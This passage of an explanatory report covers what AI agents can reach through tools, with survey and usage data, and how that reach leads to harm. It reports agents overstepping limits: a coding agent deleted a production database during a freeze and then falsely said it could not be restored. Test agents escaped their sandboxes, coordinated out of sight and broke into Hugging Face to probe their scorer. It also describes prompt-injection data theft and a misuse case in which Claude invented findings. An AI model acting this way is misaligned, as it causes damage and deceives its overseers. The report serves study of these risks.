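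Newer models do better. MindStudio, which sells software for building agents, reports OSWorld 2.0 scores of 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra, with the average time per task falling from 75 minutes to 40. These look more like partial scores than completion rates, so they aren't evidence that completion has risen from 20.6% to 72.6%. On AutomationBench, which tests automation over several steps, the score rose from 18.1% to 41.4%. In late November, *OS-Omni Benchmarks AI Agents on Cross-Platform Long-Horizon Tasks* (Ellis, 2026) reported that agents still trailed people by a wide margin on OS-Omni, a test of long tasks across computers, phones and the web.

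An agent that completes a task once may fail the next time. If a model gets a question right with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, while the chance of succeeding every time is pᵏ. With p = 0.8 and k = 5, these are 99.97% and 33%. A researcher who can check the answers may care about the first number, but a company that wants to leave an agent unsupervised needs the second.

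IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) gives a recent score of the second kind. According to OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra was correct on all five attempts for 62.5% of the questions in AA-AnalystAgent, a test based on real spreadsheets and reports. If every question were equally hard, the model's success rate per attempt would be 91%. If it always got some questions right and always got the rest wrong, the rate would be 62.5%. The true rate lies between the two. The closer it is to 91%, the more of the model's failures are occasional slips that a second attempt might avoid.

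### When tools don't help

Using a tool more often doesn't necessarily improve the results. Lin and Xu noticed that their model usually reasoned at length and ran code only near the end. They changed the training to favour correct answers that used code earlier. The first call then came after about 1,000 tokens instead of 4,000, and the average number of rounds of code per problem rose from 1.3 to 3.3. Accuracy on AIME 2025 stayed about the same. The model seems to have already been using code where it helped.

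Having two ways to do the same thing can be a disadvantage. Agents in OSWorld 2.0 could often choose between operating the screen and working directly on files with code. MiniMax M3 spent 24% of its effort going back and forth without making progress, the most of the four models in this part of the analysis. It scored zero on 45% of tasks. GPT-5.5 used code and direct file operations for 78% of its effort and scored zero on 19% of tasks. The study can't show that going back and forth caused the failures, because it has one run per model and a weaker model may do more of both.

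*LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) gives an agent separate tools for screen actions and shell commands. Its results on OSWorld 2.0 aren't directly comparable with most of the official ones, which typically come from screen actions alone. It also uses a different model to play the user and judge some of the work.

GPT-5.5 preferred to use code, which worked well on tasks with structured data but less well when a requirement appeared only on the screen. Code is usually the faster way to fill in 50 form fields, but an agent that writes the values straight into a file may never see a warning that the form would have displayed.

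## What can deployed systems reach through their tools?

A deployed system's reach depends on which tools people connect to it, whereas benchmarks measure what a model can do with tools that researchers give it. Nobody keeps a complete record of the tools people connect. One of the largest surveys comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies AI risks. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) catalogued 177,436 tools that developers published on MCP servers between November 2024 and February 2026.

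Public tools can be a sign of what most users will get later. A developer published an unofficial server for Google Calendar in December 2024. Anthropic added ready-made calendar tools to its chatbot in April 2025, and OpenAI did the same in August.

### How Stein collected and sorted the tools

Stein searched GitHub for projects that mention "mcp server" and have at least one star, which users give to projects they like. Stein also searched Smithery, a directory of MCP servers, and two popular lists. These searches produced 73,338 candidates. After Stein removed duplicates and projects without stars, Claude Sonnet 4.5 read the remaining descriptions and rejected any that were only documentation or unrelated code. That left 19,388 servers, with an average of nine tools each.

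The same model then labelled each tool as a perception, reasoning or action tool, following NIST's scheme. It classified whole servers as narrow or general-purpose, because a server usually gives access to one environment. It also matched each tool to a task in O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations. O\*NET lists 18,796 tasks, too many for the model to process at once, so the model first chose one of 12 broad areas, then a group of tasks within that area, and finally a single task.

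To check these labels, 14 people with master's degrees or doctorates in machine learning each classified 100 tools or servers without seeing the model's answers. They agreed with the model on 81% of the perception, reasoning and action labels, 78% of the broad task areas and 72% of the judgements about generality. The study also reports Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when raters agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.7 for the perception, reasoning and action labels but only 0.3 for generality, so the findings about general-purpose tools are less reliable.

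Stein estimated use from monthly downloads on NPM and PyPI, two services that developers install software from. Only 3,854 of the servers, about a fifth, had download figures.

### From reading to acting

Action tools made up 27% of tool downloads in November 2024 and 65% in February 2026. General-purpose tools rose from 41% to 50%. Over the whole period, the tools that people downloaded differed a great deal from the tools that developers published:

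| Kind of tool | Share of published tools | Share of downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 50.6% | 31.7% |
| Reasoning | 13.4% | 3.3% |
| Action | 36.0% | 64.8% |
| General-purpose (may be any of the above) | 14.3% | 45.4% |

Action tools had almost the same share over the whole period as in the last month. Most downloads came late in the period, so their share had probably reached about 65% some months earlier and then levelled off.

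The early growth came mainly from tools for particular programs, and the later growth from tools that operate a browser or a whole computer. Microsoft's Playwright server, for example, lets a model click and type on web pages. Among servers published by registered companies, action tools' share of downloads rose even more, from 21% to 71%.

About 94% of general-purpose server downloads included some ability to act, while 95% of downloaded perception tools were narrow. A growing share of what agents can change is therefore on the open web or a user's own computer, where tool calls are harder to check.

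### What a download can't show

Download counts don't measure tool calls, because a developer may install a server and never use it. Automated reinstalls can also inflate the counts, as they can for MCP's software kits. The counts leave out people who add a ready-made connector to a chatbot and most people who use remote servers, because they don't download anything. Companies' private tools are also missing. Stein warns that the figures may mostly show which tools developers are trying out.

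The study also counts one download of a server as a use of every tool on it. Suppose 100 people install a server with a single search tool, and another 100 install a browser server with 20 tools, 15 of which are action tools. That counts as 100 + 2,000 = 2,100 tool downloads, and 1,500 of them, or 71%, are of action tools. But half of these people only wanted to search, and the others may use the browser mostly to read. Some of the rise in action tools could therefore come from popular servers that offer more of them.

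The top 13 servers on NPM had 79% of its downloads, and the top 13 on PyPI had 43%, so the overall shares could change noticeably if the model misclassified one of these servers.

The figures for countries are weaker still, because they cover only PyPI and stop in October 2025. The US share of downloads is about half in the paper's results but 57% in its conclusion, with no explanation for the difference. PyPI's users are mostly Western, so the figure for China's share, about 5% for action tools, is probably an underestimate.

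These problems make the exact percentages doubtful, but they probably don't explain all of the growth. Monthly downloads rose from about 80,000 in January 2025 to 14 million in February 2026, while the number of public tools rose from about 4,900 to 177,000. In August 2026 the security company Island reported scanning 475,865 tools (Mitchell, 2026, *Island flags security concerns in nearly half of MCP servers*). Island collected its tools differently, so the difference between its total and the earlier 177,000 doesn't measure growth.

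### What are the tools for?

Tools for software development and other IT work made up 67% of published tools and 90% of server downloads. Tools for business management, finance and customer service made up 18% of published tools but only 5% of server downloads. Download counts are skewed towards programmers, who are used to installing software this way. Stein puts the share of IT tools at 80% in Smithery's usage counts, which include servers that run remotely.

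To estimate how much could go wrong, Stein used an O\*NET survey that asks workers how their decisions affect other people and their employer's reputation or finances. Most action tools matched occupations in the middle of this scale, such as computer systems administration, but finance had more action tools than its high stakes would predict. Stein also found a few public servers for managing medication, filing taxes and drafting legal documents.

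The scale rates whole occupations, though, and a tool may help with only a minor part of the job. The medical tools, for instance, typically processed images and didn't authorize prescriptions.

The number of payment servers rose 34-fold, from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026, roughly in line with the number of public tools, which rose 36-fold. The count may include servers that can't pay for anything. Stein describes the 1,578 servers as able to execute payments, but the chart's caption refers to servers with "any tools for payments". Claude sorted payment servers into four levels: those that only display payment information, those that create a payment request, those that pay through a company such as Stripe, and those that pay directly, for example in cryptocurrency.

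Cryptocurrency tools particularly concern financial regulators because cryptocurrency payments are harder to reverse and face less oversight. The institute developed its monitoring of these tools partly with the Bank of England.

### AI systems that write tools

A coding agent can write an MCP server that other AI systems then use. Stein looked for signs of this in each project's history, such as changes that list a coding agent as co-author or settings files with names that coding agents use. Such signs appeared within 30 days for 6% of the servers created in January 2025 and 62% of those created in February 2026. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, accounted for 69% of the servers with signs of AI help. These servers also offered more tools than the others, about 12 each compared with 8.

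This method misses a lot of AI help. Stein ran a commercial detector of AI-written text on the descriptions of 197 projects, and it flagged 85 of them. Only 24 of those 85 also showed signs of a coding agent, perhaps because many developers had copied text from a chatbot. The method can also overcount, because a single mention of an AI tool is enough to classify a server as AI-assisted. And some of the rise may reflect a move to coding agents that sign their work.

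Even so, the finding is relevant to the argument that tools increase an agent's influence most when they help make more tools. Once a coding agent has written a calendar server, any number of assistants can install it. The supply of tools then depends less on how much time programmers have. People who can't program may also be able to make their own tools. OpenAI reports that office workers increasingly use its coding agent, Codex, to build small tools that used to require an engineer.

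The study doesn't show that AI systems are equipping themselves with new tools. The UK AI Security Institute's *How are AI Agents used?*, a summary of the study, goes beyond the evidence when it claims that human developers no longer limit how fast new tools appear. Signs of AI help show only that a coding agent took some part in a project, not whose idea the project was, how much of the code the agent wrote or whether the same agent ever used the finished server.

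To equip itself, a system would have to recognize that it lacked a tool, write one, install it and obtain any passwords it needed, all without a person asking. An agent with an unrestricted shell could probably install the tool, since installing a server can take a single typed command. Whether it could do the rest depends largely on its permissions, which the study doesn't measure. Agents might also write temporary tools as they need them and never publish them. Stein acknowledges that monitoring public servers would stop being useful if this became common.

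### What commercial agents can act on

Public servers show what developers could connect to an agent, but not what finished products can do. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 widely used or prominent products available at the end of 2025: 12 chat applications, 5 browser agents and 13 platforms for automating business tasks. Twenty supported MCP.

The products differed in what they could change. Terminal agents could edit files and run commands, browser agents could click and type on web pages, and most of the business platforms could update customer records. The products also differed in autonomy. In an ordinary chat, Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT carried out one set of actions and then waited for the user's next message. Six of the business platforms could run agents that started work when an email arrived or a database changed, without anyone involved.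 An office assistant set up this way could move a meeting overnight because a guest asked it to by email.

Some products can also reach websites whose owners may not want automated visitors. Six identified themselves to websites much as an ordinary Chrome browser does. Browser Use advertised that its agent could get past systems designed to block bots. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically, so that a website could verify where they came from.

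The index relies on public information and some correspondence with the companies, and the researchers didn't test how the agents behaved. They included only products with write access, so the index doesn't measure how common write access is among AI products. Its predecessor, *The AI Agent Index* (2025), used broader criteria and covered 67 systems, so the later index's smaller number doesn't mean that there are fewer agents. Both editions report that little public information about safety was available. In the later one, the researchers found none for 135 of the 240 safety entries.

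### What do records of use show?

AI companies can study tool calls directly. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used Claude to classify 998,481 calls that the company's models made in customers' systems. Nearly half were for software engineering, far below the 90% of downloads in Stein's data, even though coding tasks involve many calls and are therefore overrepresented in Anthropic's sample. So downloads probably do exaggerate how much of agents' work is programming.

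Most of the calls seemed to carry little risk. About 80% came from systems with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% seemed to have a person involved in some way. Only 0.8%, or about 8,000 calls, appeared irreversible. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is emailing a customer, so the office assistant's email to Ana would count, but moving her meeting would not.

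Claude sometimes labeled calls as having human involvement when they had none, so 73% is best treated as an upper limit. It found signs of human involvement in 87% of calls for the simplest tasks but only 67% for highly complex ones. Approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

People also give an agent more freedom as they get used to it. New users of Claude Code let it act without their approval of each step about 20% of the time, while people who had used it for 750 sessions did so more than 40% of the time. The experienced users interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%, so they seem to still supervise it, but in a different way.

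*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz et al., 2026) reports similar records from OpenAI. In one week in June 2026, 60.3% of turns in Codex called at least one tool, compared with 21.9% in ChatGPT. So tools are common even in a product that people use mainly for conversation, although many of ChatGPT's tool calls may only search the web.

Use of agents was very uneven. Among people who had used either product in the past 28 days, Codex users made up fewer than 1% of those with personal accounts, 17.3% of those with business accounts and close to 100% of OpenAI's own staff. Differences this large between people with access to the same product suggest that adoption also depends on their skills, their employer's rules and which files they can connect. More than 10% of Codex users ran at least three agents at once at some point each week. The Next Web points out that every figure in the study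 comes from OpenAI, which profits from selling Codex. Anthropic has the same conflict of interest when it reports on Claude.

Surveys can cover private systems that public records miss. Stein cites a 2025 survey by Pan and colleagues of 306 people who build agents. Of the 69 who said what their agents were for, 48% reported technology, 44% finance and banking, 42% corporate services and 17% legal compliance. A share of respondents isn't directly comparable with a share of downloads, but finance is so much more prominent in the survey than in the downloads that banks may well be using agents with tools they don't publish. In the same survey, 68% limited their agents, typically to ten steps or fewer before a person intervened.

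Staufer and colleagues cite a mid-2025 McKinsey survey in which 62% of 1,993 companies were at least experimenting with agents. "Experimenting" can mean very little, so everyday use could still be low.

### What has wider reach achieved?

The best-documented benefits are in programming. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks set by Anthropic's own staff doubled, and the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. But Claude judged which sessions succeeded, and the improvement may have come more from better models than from better tools.

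People are also giving agents larger jobs. In the first half of 2026, the share of individual Codex users who requested at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold. Using data from about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, Anthropic estimated that the value of the typical task, based on what freelancers charge for similar work, rose about 25% over seven months. Both results measure what people requested more directly than what the agents delivered.

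Measures of output can be misleading too. The median employee in a legal role at OpenAI generated 13 times as many tokens with the company's products in June 2026 as in November 2025. Generating more text doesn't necessarily mean doing more useful work, and someone may have to check it all.

Johnston and colleagues cite several studies that examine the effects on work more directly. Yang and colleagues compared similar tasks on two Perplexity products, a search service and a more autonomous agent. The agent did more of the work, finished sooner and led people to attempt a wider range of tasks. In a field experiment by Dillon and colleagues, workers with an AI tool for email, meetings and writing saved time, especially on email, but showed little sign of doing more or different work. Demirer and colleagues found that large gains on single tasks may add much less to a company's final output,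 because later steps still depend on people.

### Money and hired staff

In April 2026, Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents in real settings, opened a shop in San Francisco called Andon Market. Its manager is Luna, an AI agent that runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and was given money to spend and allowed to hire people. Andon Labs began with a vending machine in Anthropic's office and moved on to shops and cafes within a year, as Lichtenberg reports in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (2026).

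According to SFist (2026), Luna could use the company's credit card and had two main instructions, to spend less than $100,000 and to make a profit. It chose the shop's prices, opening hours, decor and products, which included tote bags, games and books about AI. Some of its purchases were poor, including the one that gave Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) its title.

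Luna also advertised jobs in the shop, interviewed applicants by phone and decided whom to hire, according to Andon Labs, as quoted by the trade publication blooloop. Luna got the shop ready for its opening day but failed to schedule any staff.

People still did much of what made this possible. Andon Labs found Luna a shop, signed the three-year lease, provided the money and set the budget. The employees did the physical work, which Luna could not have done itself through any software.

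Luna predicted that the shop would make a profit within three months, but its founders thought this unlikely, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. These reports show that an agent with a budget and a lot of help can open a shop and hire staff, but they cover only the first few weeks, which is too soon to tell whether it can run one well.

The experiment also reveals a gap in Stein's count of payment servers. An agent that can operate a browser may be able to buy things without any tool designed for payments, by typing a card number into an online shop.

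### Laboratories and robots

There is much less evidence of deployed language models acting through laboratory equipment or robots. Anthropic's sample included a group of tool calls for moving metallic sodium and containers of reactive chemicals in laboratories. Claude gave these calls one of the highest average risk scores, 4.8 out of 10, but an autonomy score of only 2.9, which suggests that the systems were mostly following people's explicit instructions. Anthropic can't tell whether calls like these were real or simulated.

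Stein found public tools for navigating drones, and the study's categories also cover robotic arms and laboratory instruments. A published drone tool shows that someone has written code to connect a model to a drone, but not that a model has used it to fly one, or done so successfully.

In 2023, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University presented Coscientist, which connected GPT-4 to web search, technical documentation, a code interpreter and a liquid-dispensing robot. Asked to carry out two well-known types of chemical reaction, it looked up suitable conditions, chose among the available chemicals and wrote the program that controlled the robot. Chemical analysis found the intended products. People had set up the equipment and moved the sample plates by hand, and chemists already knew how to make the products.

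## When does wider reach lead to harm?

A language model can make a mistake, carry out a criminal's request or pursue an aim that nobody gave it. These can cause harm outside the system only through what the system does directly or through a person who believes what it writes. How much harm they cause therefore depends partly on the model's tools and permissions.

### From a fault to damage

In *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues at Apollo Research, which studies the risks of advanced AI, trace this chain backwards from the damage. A system affects the world through its behaviour, which depends on what it can do, what it tends to do, and its affordances, which are the resources and opportunities it has for affecting the world, such as an internet connection. Training, security and decisions about who may use the system come earlier in the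 chain.

Affordances include what we have called reach, as well as the number of people a system deals with. A chatbot with no tools gains affordances when its developer releases it to millions of people instead of a hundred testers.

Sharkey and colleagues use affordances to separate three meanings of "capability":

- Absolute capabilities are everything the system could do if it had whatever affordances it needed.
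- Contextual capabilities are what it can do now, with the affordances it has.
- Reachable capabilities also include what it could do with any further affordances that it could obtain from its present situation.

A model that knows how to browse the web but has no internet connection has browsing among its absolute capabilities only. A model that can't add two six-digit numbers but has a browser can find a calculator online, so adding them is among its reachable capabilities.

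A new tool can make a system more dangerous even though the model stays the same. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) gives email as an example, since a system can't use its ability to send messages until someone connects it to a mail service. The paper's more worrying example is a system that can create cloud accounts and manage their credentials, because it may be able to give itself more computing power or wider permissions.

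A list of a system's tools describes only what it can do now. Its reachable capabilities also include any access it could gain by using those tools, any further access it could gain from that, and so on. For example, an assistant that can read its user's email can also read the password-reset links that other services send there. Its reachable capabilities may therefore include most of the user's accounts, even though the harness gives it only an email tool.

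### One error with different permissions

Suppose a company keeps its customer records in one database and an outdated copy in another. An employee asks an AI system to help delete the copy, and the system confuses the two.

| What the system can do | What the confusion costs |
|---|---|
| Only answer in a chat | A wrong sentence, which the employee may notice |
| Delete a database if the employee approves | The records, if the employee approves without checking |
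| Delete a database without approval, but not its backups | The time it takes to restore the records |
| Delete a database and its backups without approval | The records |

The model makes the same error in every row. In the first case, the employee could still lose the records by following the bad advice, but they would have to run the deletion themselves and might notice the database's name as they did it.

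### Mistakes with live data

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses, was testing a coding agent from the company Replit. He had declared a freeze, during which the agent was supposed to change nothing. The agent still deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025).

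The freeze was an instruction, and the agent still had permission to change the live database. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, confirmed that an agent working in development had deleted data from production, the version of a system that its users depend on. He called this unacceptable and said it should never be possible. Replit then began automatically separating development databases from production databases and improved its tools for restoring data.

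The agent also told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the database, but he did. This second error was only a false statement, but Lemkin could have lost the data if he had believed it. When he questioned the agent, it wrote that it had panicked. That is weak evidence of what went wrong, because a model can write a plausible explanation without any record of why it acted. Masad's confirmation is much stronger evidence that the agent had access it shouldn't have had.

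Alexey Grigorev, an engineer who runs online courses, lost far more of his system in February 2026. He describes the accident in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, written under the name alexeyondata. Grigorev was using Claude Code to set up a website with Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud services. Terraform lists the services it manages in a "state file", which Grigorev had left on his old computer. Without this file, Terraform had no record of his existing services and began to create duplicates.

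Grigorev stopped the process and asked the agent to delete only the duplicates. While it worked, he copied in the old state file, and the agent started using it without his noticing. The agent then ran Terraform's command for destroying everything listed in the state file. This should have removed only the duplicates, but because the agent was using the old file, it removed the platform behind his courses. The lost data included two and a half years of students' homework and projects, with 1,943,200 rows in one table.

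The agent could cause the harm because it had permission to run destructive commands on live services without Grigorev reviewing each one. Against Claude's advice, he had also put the new website in the same setup as the courses, to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. Commands meant for the website could then affect the courses too, although the agent had gained no new tool.

Grigorev's automatic backups disappeared along with the database. Amazon, which hosted the platform, found a copy that he couldn't see from his account and restored it about 24 hours after the deletion. He now reviews Terraform's plans himself and no longer lets agents run its commands. Fortune (2026) traces the accident to a small setup mistake on a new laptop, and Grigorev blames himself for relying too heavily on the agent. Both explanations seem fair. Someone working without an agent could have made the same mistake,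 but would probably have had to read the list of services before destroying them.

Lemkin and Grigorev both got their data back because a usable copy had survived. If an agent can delete the backups too, an error that would have taken a day to fix may be permanent.

### Instructions hidden in what a model reads

An outsider can also make a well-meaning user's system do damage. In prompt injection, the outsider puts instructions into a web page, email or document that the model will read. The model receives this text and the user's request as one sequence of tokens, and it can't reliably tell which instructions to follow.

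In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) warns against giving one AI system access to private data, exposure to untrusted text, and a way to send information out. An attacker can then steal the data by putting instructions in the text that tell the model to send it to them.

Suppose the office assistant can read its user's email and send replies. A stranger sends a message asking it to forward the user's confidential contracts. The assistant may comply, even though every tool is working as its developer intended. The attack requires the assistant to receive the stranger's message, have access to the contracts, and be able to send them.

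A tool may be able to send information out even if it doesn't look like a messaging tool. Loading an image from a website, for example, sends the site a request, and that request can carry information. So a browser classed as a perception tool because it fetches pages may also be able to leak what the model has read. Users can also miss the danger when they add tools one at a time. Someone who connects an email server in March and a browser in April may approve each without considering what they can do together.

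When models were just beginning to use tools, security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders argued in *Nervous About ChatGPT?* (2023) that looking things up or doing calculations carries little risk, while sending messages to other people or controlling locks and machines carries much more. Combining these kinds of tools amplifies the risks of each. They imagined a system that uses simple tools to find someone's phone number, record their voice, impersonate them to their bank and empty the account.

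Willison's combination is narrower because it explains only data theft. An injected instruction can do other damage with less access. If the assistant reads a stranger's email and has permission to delete meetings, the stranger may be able to wipe the user's calendar without getting any information back. Preventing the assistant from sending data out therefore doesn't protect against destructive actions.

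Security researchers have found versions of the data-theft problem in many products. Willison lists ChatGPT and its plugins in 2023, Slack and several Microsoft and Google products in 2024, and GitHub's official MCP server in 2025. That server had all the access an attacker needed because it could read public comments from anyone, look at private code and publish changes.

These findings show that attacks were possible, but not that criminals had used them. Willison reports that companies promptly fixed almost all of the problems, usually by blocking the route by which stolen data could leave. But each fix protects only that company's product, so a user who combines tools from several suppliers can recreate the danger even if each supplier has been careful.

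### Misuse by the person in charge

Sometimes the person giving an AI system instructions is the attacker. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group that used Claude Code to target about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and attributed it to the Chinese state. It confirmed a handful of successful intrusions, in which the attackers obtained data and login details.

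The attackers used MCP to connect Claude to a browser and to computers where it could run standard security software. Permission to run commands on those computers mattered most, because it let the model carry out intrusions instead of only describing them. The attackers granted this access themselves, so the harness's permissions did not protect the victims. As the model obtained passwords, it could also use the victims' own systems.

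Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the hands-on work. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the next stage. People still chose the targets and decided when to proceed. They had persuaded Claude that it was doing defensive testing for a legitimate security company, and had split the work into tasks that each looked harmless.

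Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them. For instance, it claimed to have login details that didn't work, so the attackers had to check its results. This unreliability helped the victims, but it would hurt a company that used Claude to look for weaknesses in its own network.

Over ten days, Anthropic banned the accounts it identified and notified affected organisations where appropriate. The company can see only how people use Claude, so its report can't show what the group did with other models. It is also unclear how many of the intrusions depended on AI, since a well-funded state group could have attacked some of these targets anyway. The tools most clearly helped by letting a few people attack many targets at once.

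Misuse has continued since then. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including scams, surveillance and influence campaigns. According to CyberScoop, one was a Russia-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations.

### Actions that nobody authorised

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, the site for sharing models, without being told to. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was testing how well several models could exploit software flaws. An unreleased research model was responsible for most of the attack. OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes without internet access and meant to isolate them from one another.

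The sandboxes had access to an internal service for installing software, which could connect to the internet. The agents found flaws in the service, used it to leave messages for one another, and got onto the internet through it. Internet access was therefore among their reachable capabilities, though not their contextual ones.

The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took full control of one. They obtained a limited amount of private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. They also broke into a customer's application on Modal, another cloud service, and later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI says the incident didn't affect its customers' data or its products.

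Researchers from the outside organisations METR and Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack.

Many of these agents were working on tasks they couldn't solve. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board were among those 198. The agents found a way to produce the right answers by cheating, but they expected the automatic scorer to reject answers obtained that way. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. According to OpenAI, the scorer it was using didn't check how answers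 were obtained, so the attack didn't improve the agents' scores.

The case gives some support to instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals tend to acquire the same means. OpenAI reports that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and started looking for access, information and credentials that could help the whole group. But this happened during a test that encouraged them to find security flaws, and OpenAI found that an earlier training run had reinforced similar cheating. The incident is therefore weak evidence of what an agent would do with an ordinary office task.

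OpenAI's research model also shows why safety checks can't wait until a company releases a model. OpenAI had not released it to anyone, yet it could still affect other companies. Sharkey and colleagues had argued that the difference between training and deployment matters only because it usually reflects a difference in affordances.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs. One of its teams had seen agents leaving messages and using the internet in late May. The managers who dealt with a related security problem in early July didn't know how significant this was. They fixed the software service, and the tests resumed. After discovering the breach, OpenAI quarantined the research model, delayed some of its training runs and tightened security on its research network.

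OpenAI also argues in its technical report that the safeguards on its public products would have detected the attack. That is plausible, but it is the company's own judgement about safeguards it had not applied. The outside researchers spent only six days at OpenAI and concentrated on the week of 7–13 July. They didn't check the claims in OpenAI's report or examine the later break-in at the company's research cluster.

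### Influence without action tools

A system with no tools can still affect the world if its words change what people do. Sharkey and colleagues consider a very capable system that can communicate only with researchers, through a single terminal. If it could persuade them to connect it to the internet, its reachable capabilities would be far larger than its contextual ones. This example is hypothetical, but something similar happened between agents during the attack on Hugging Face. When one agent hesitated to run unauthorised code, another told it to go ahead and set a six-minute deadline.

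Removing an AI system's action tools prevents many kinds of damage, but the system can still influence the people it talks to. Acting through people is usually slower than calling a tool, and any of them may refuse or ask a colleague. But an employee who believes a chatbot's false warning may use their own permissions to transfer money or delete files that no developer would have let the chatbot touch. The harm also grows with the number of people who use the chatbot. If its bad advice changes the decision of one person in 10,000, it affects 10 people out of 100,000 but 10,000 people out of 100 million.

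### How often does wide reach cause harm?

Most uses of tools probably do no serious damage. In the sample of nearly a million tool calls described earlier, fewer than 1% appeared irreversible, and many irreversible actions are what the user wants. But we can't tell from this sample or the cases above how often agents cause harm.

Calculating a rate of harm requires a count of harmful events and a count of the occasions on which one could have happened. The available counts of harmful events are incomplete. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported cases, includes the Replit deletion and reproduces articles such as The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025), but it can't include accidents that companies keep private. Lemkin and Grigorev chose to write publicly about theirs, though a bank that lost records the same way might have good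 reasons not to.

AI companies publish selected cases as well. WDBO quotes Anthropic as saying that the examples in its September 2026 report "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it has found. In another analysis, Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for breaking its rules on cyber activity. Those accounts would be about one in 12,000 if 10 million accounts had been active, or one in 120,000 if 100 million had been. Even with the correct total, this fraction wouldn't show how often users caused damage, because some banned users may have achieved nothing and other users may have caused damage without being detected.

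The result can also depend heavily on the choice of denominator. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the tests that led to the attack on Hugging Face. If that means at least 20,000, the 700 attackers were at most 3.5% of them. But of the 533 agents active on the message board while the attack was growing, more than 90% quickly joined in. The first figure measures how common the behaviour was across the whole test. Someone deciding whether to let agents communicate would care much more about the second, because it measures what agents did once they had found the others.

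The information needed to calculate a rate of harm in ordinary use is split between AI companies and their customers. A company may have records of every tool call but not know whether a deleted database was valuable or only a test. The customer knows how much harm the deletion did but not how many other customers made similar calls safely. A useful rate would combine both kinds of information and be calculated separately for each kind of permission, because adding millions of harmless web searches to the denominator would make deleting databases look safer than it is.

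Outside investigators could supply some of the missing information. METR has called for independent inquiries into serious misbehaviour by agents, covering which safeguards were active, what caused the behaviour and whether the developer's fixes address that cause. The Decoder reports that METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months. Such inquiries would help show whether a particular failure is likely to happen again, but cases where nothing went wrong would still not be counted.

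A company can't easily work out how much harm an agent will cause by running a short trial. If the agent completes 1,000 independent tasks without an accident, the company can be 95% confident only that the accident rate is below about 3 in 1,000. Rarer accidents can still be the most expensive. Suppose an agent makes a £10 mistake in one task out of 100, which costs an average of 10p per task. If it also destroys records worth £1 million in one task out of 100,000, that adds an average of £10 per task, or 100 times as much. There is a 99% chance that no records would be destroyed in a trial of 1,000 tasks.

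## How can a system's reach be limited?

The most radical way to limit a system's reach is to restrict it to giving advice. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed this in 2012 and called it "tool AI", with "tool" meaning the whole system. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and shows the driver the best one. The driver can follow that route, ignore it or change the settings.

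Karnofsky's proposal, which the essayist Gwern quotes at length in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, divides a system's work into two steps. Any system first calculates which action would best achieve some result. An agent then carries out the action, while a tool AI describes it to a person, along with its likely effects and the alternatives. Programmers can nearly always separate these steps, so Karnofsky thought that even a very advanced AI could run in "tool mode", which would be "extraordinarily useful but far more safe".

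A person who checks every plan may still approve a bad one. Stuart Armstrong, who studies risks from AI, pointed out that the system's summary of a plan may leave out the most important drawback. People are also likely to check less as they come to trust the system.

*Tools want to become agents*, a post on a discussion forum, adds that the best plan an AI adviser could suggest for almost any goal might be to turn it into an agent, because a capable AI is one of its owner's most useful resources. One reader objected that a system told to do a limited task and stop would have no reason to suggest this. Another replied that even if the system stopped after suggesting a plan, the plan could still turn it into an agent. A third raised what now looks like the most realistic of these worries, that people would gradually turn advisers into agents themselves because each small step would seem like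 a good idea at the time.

### Do advisers lose to agents?

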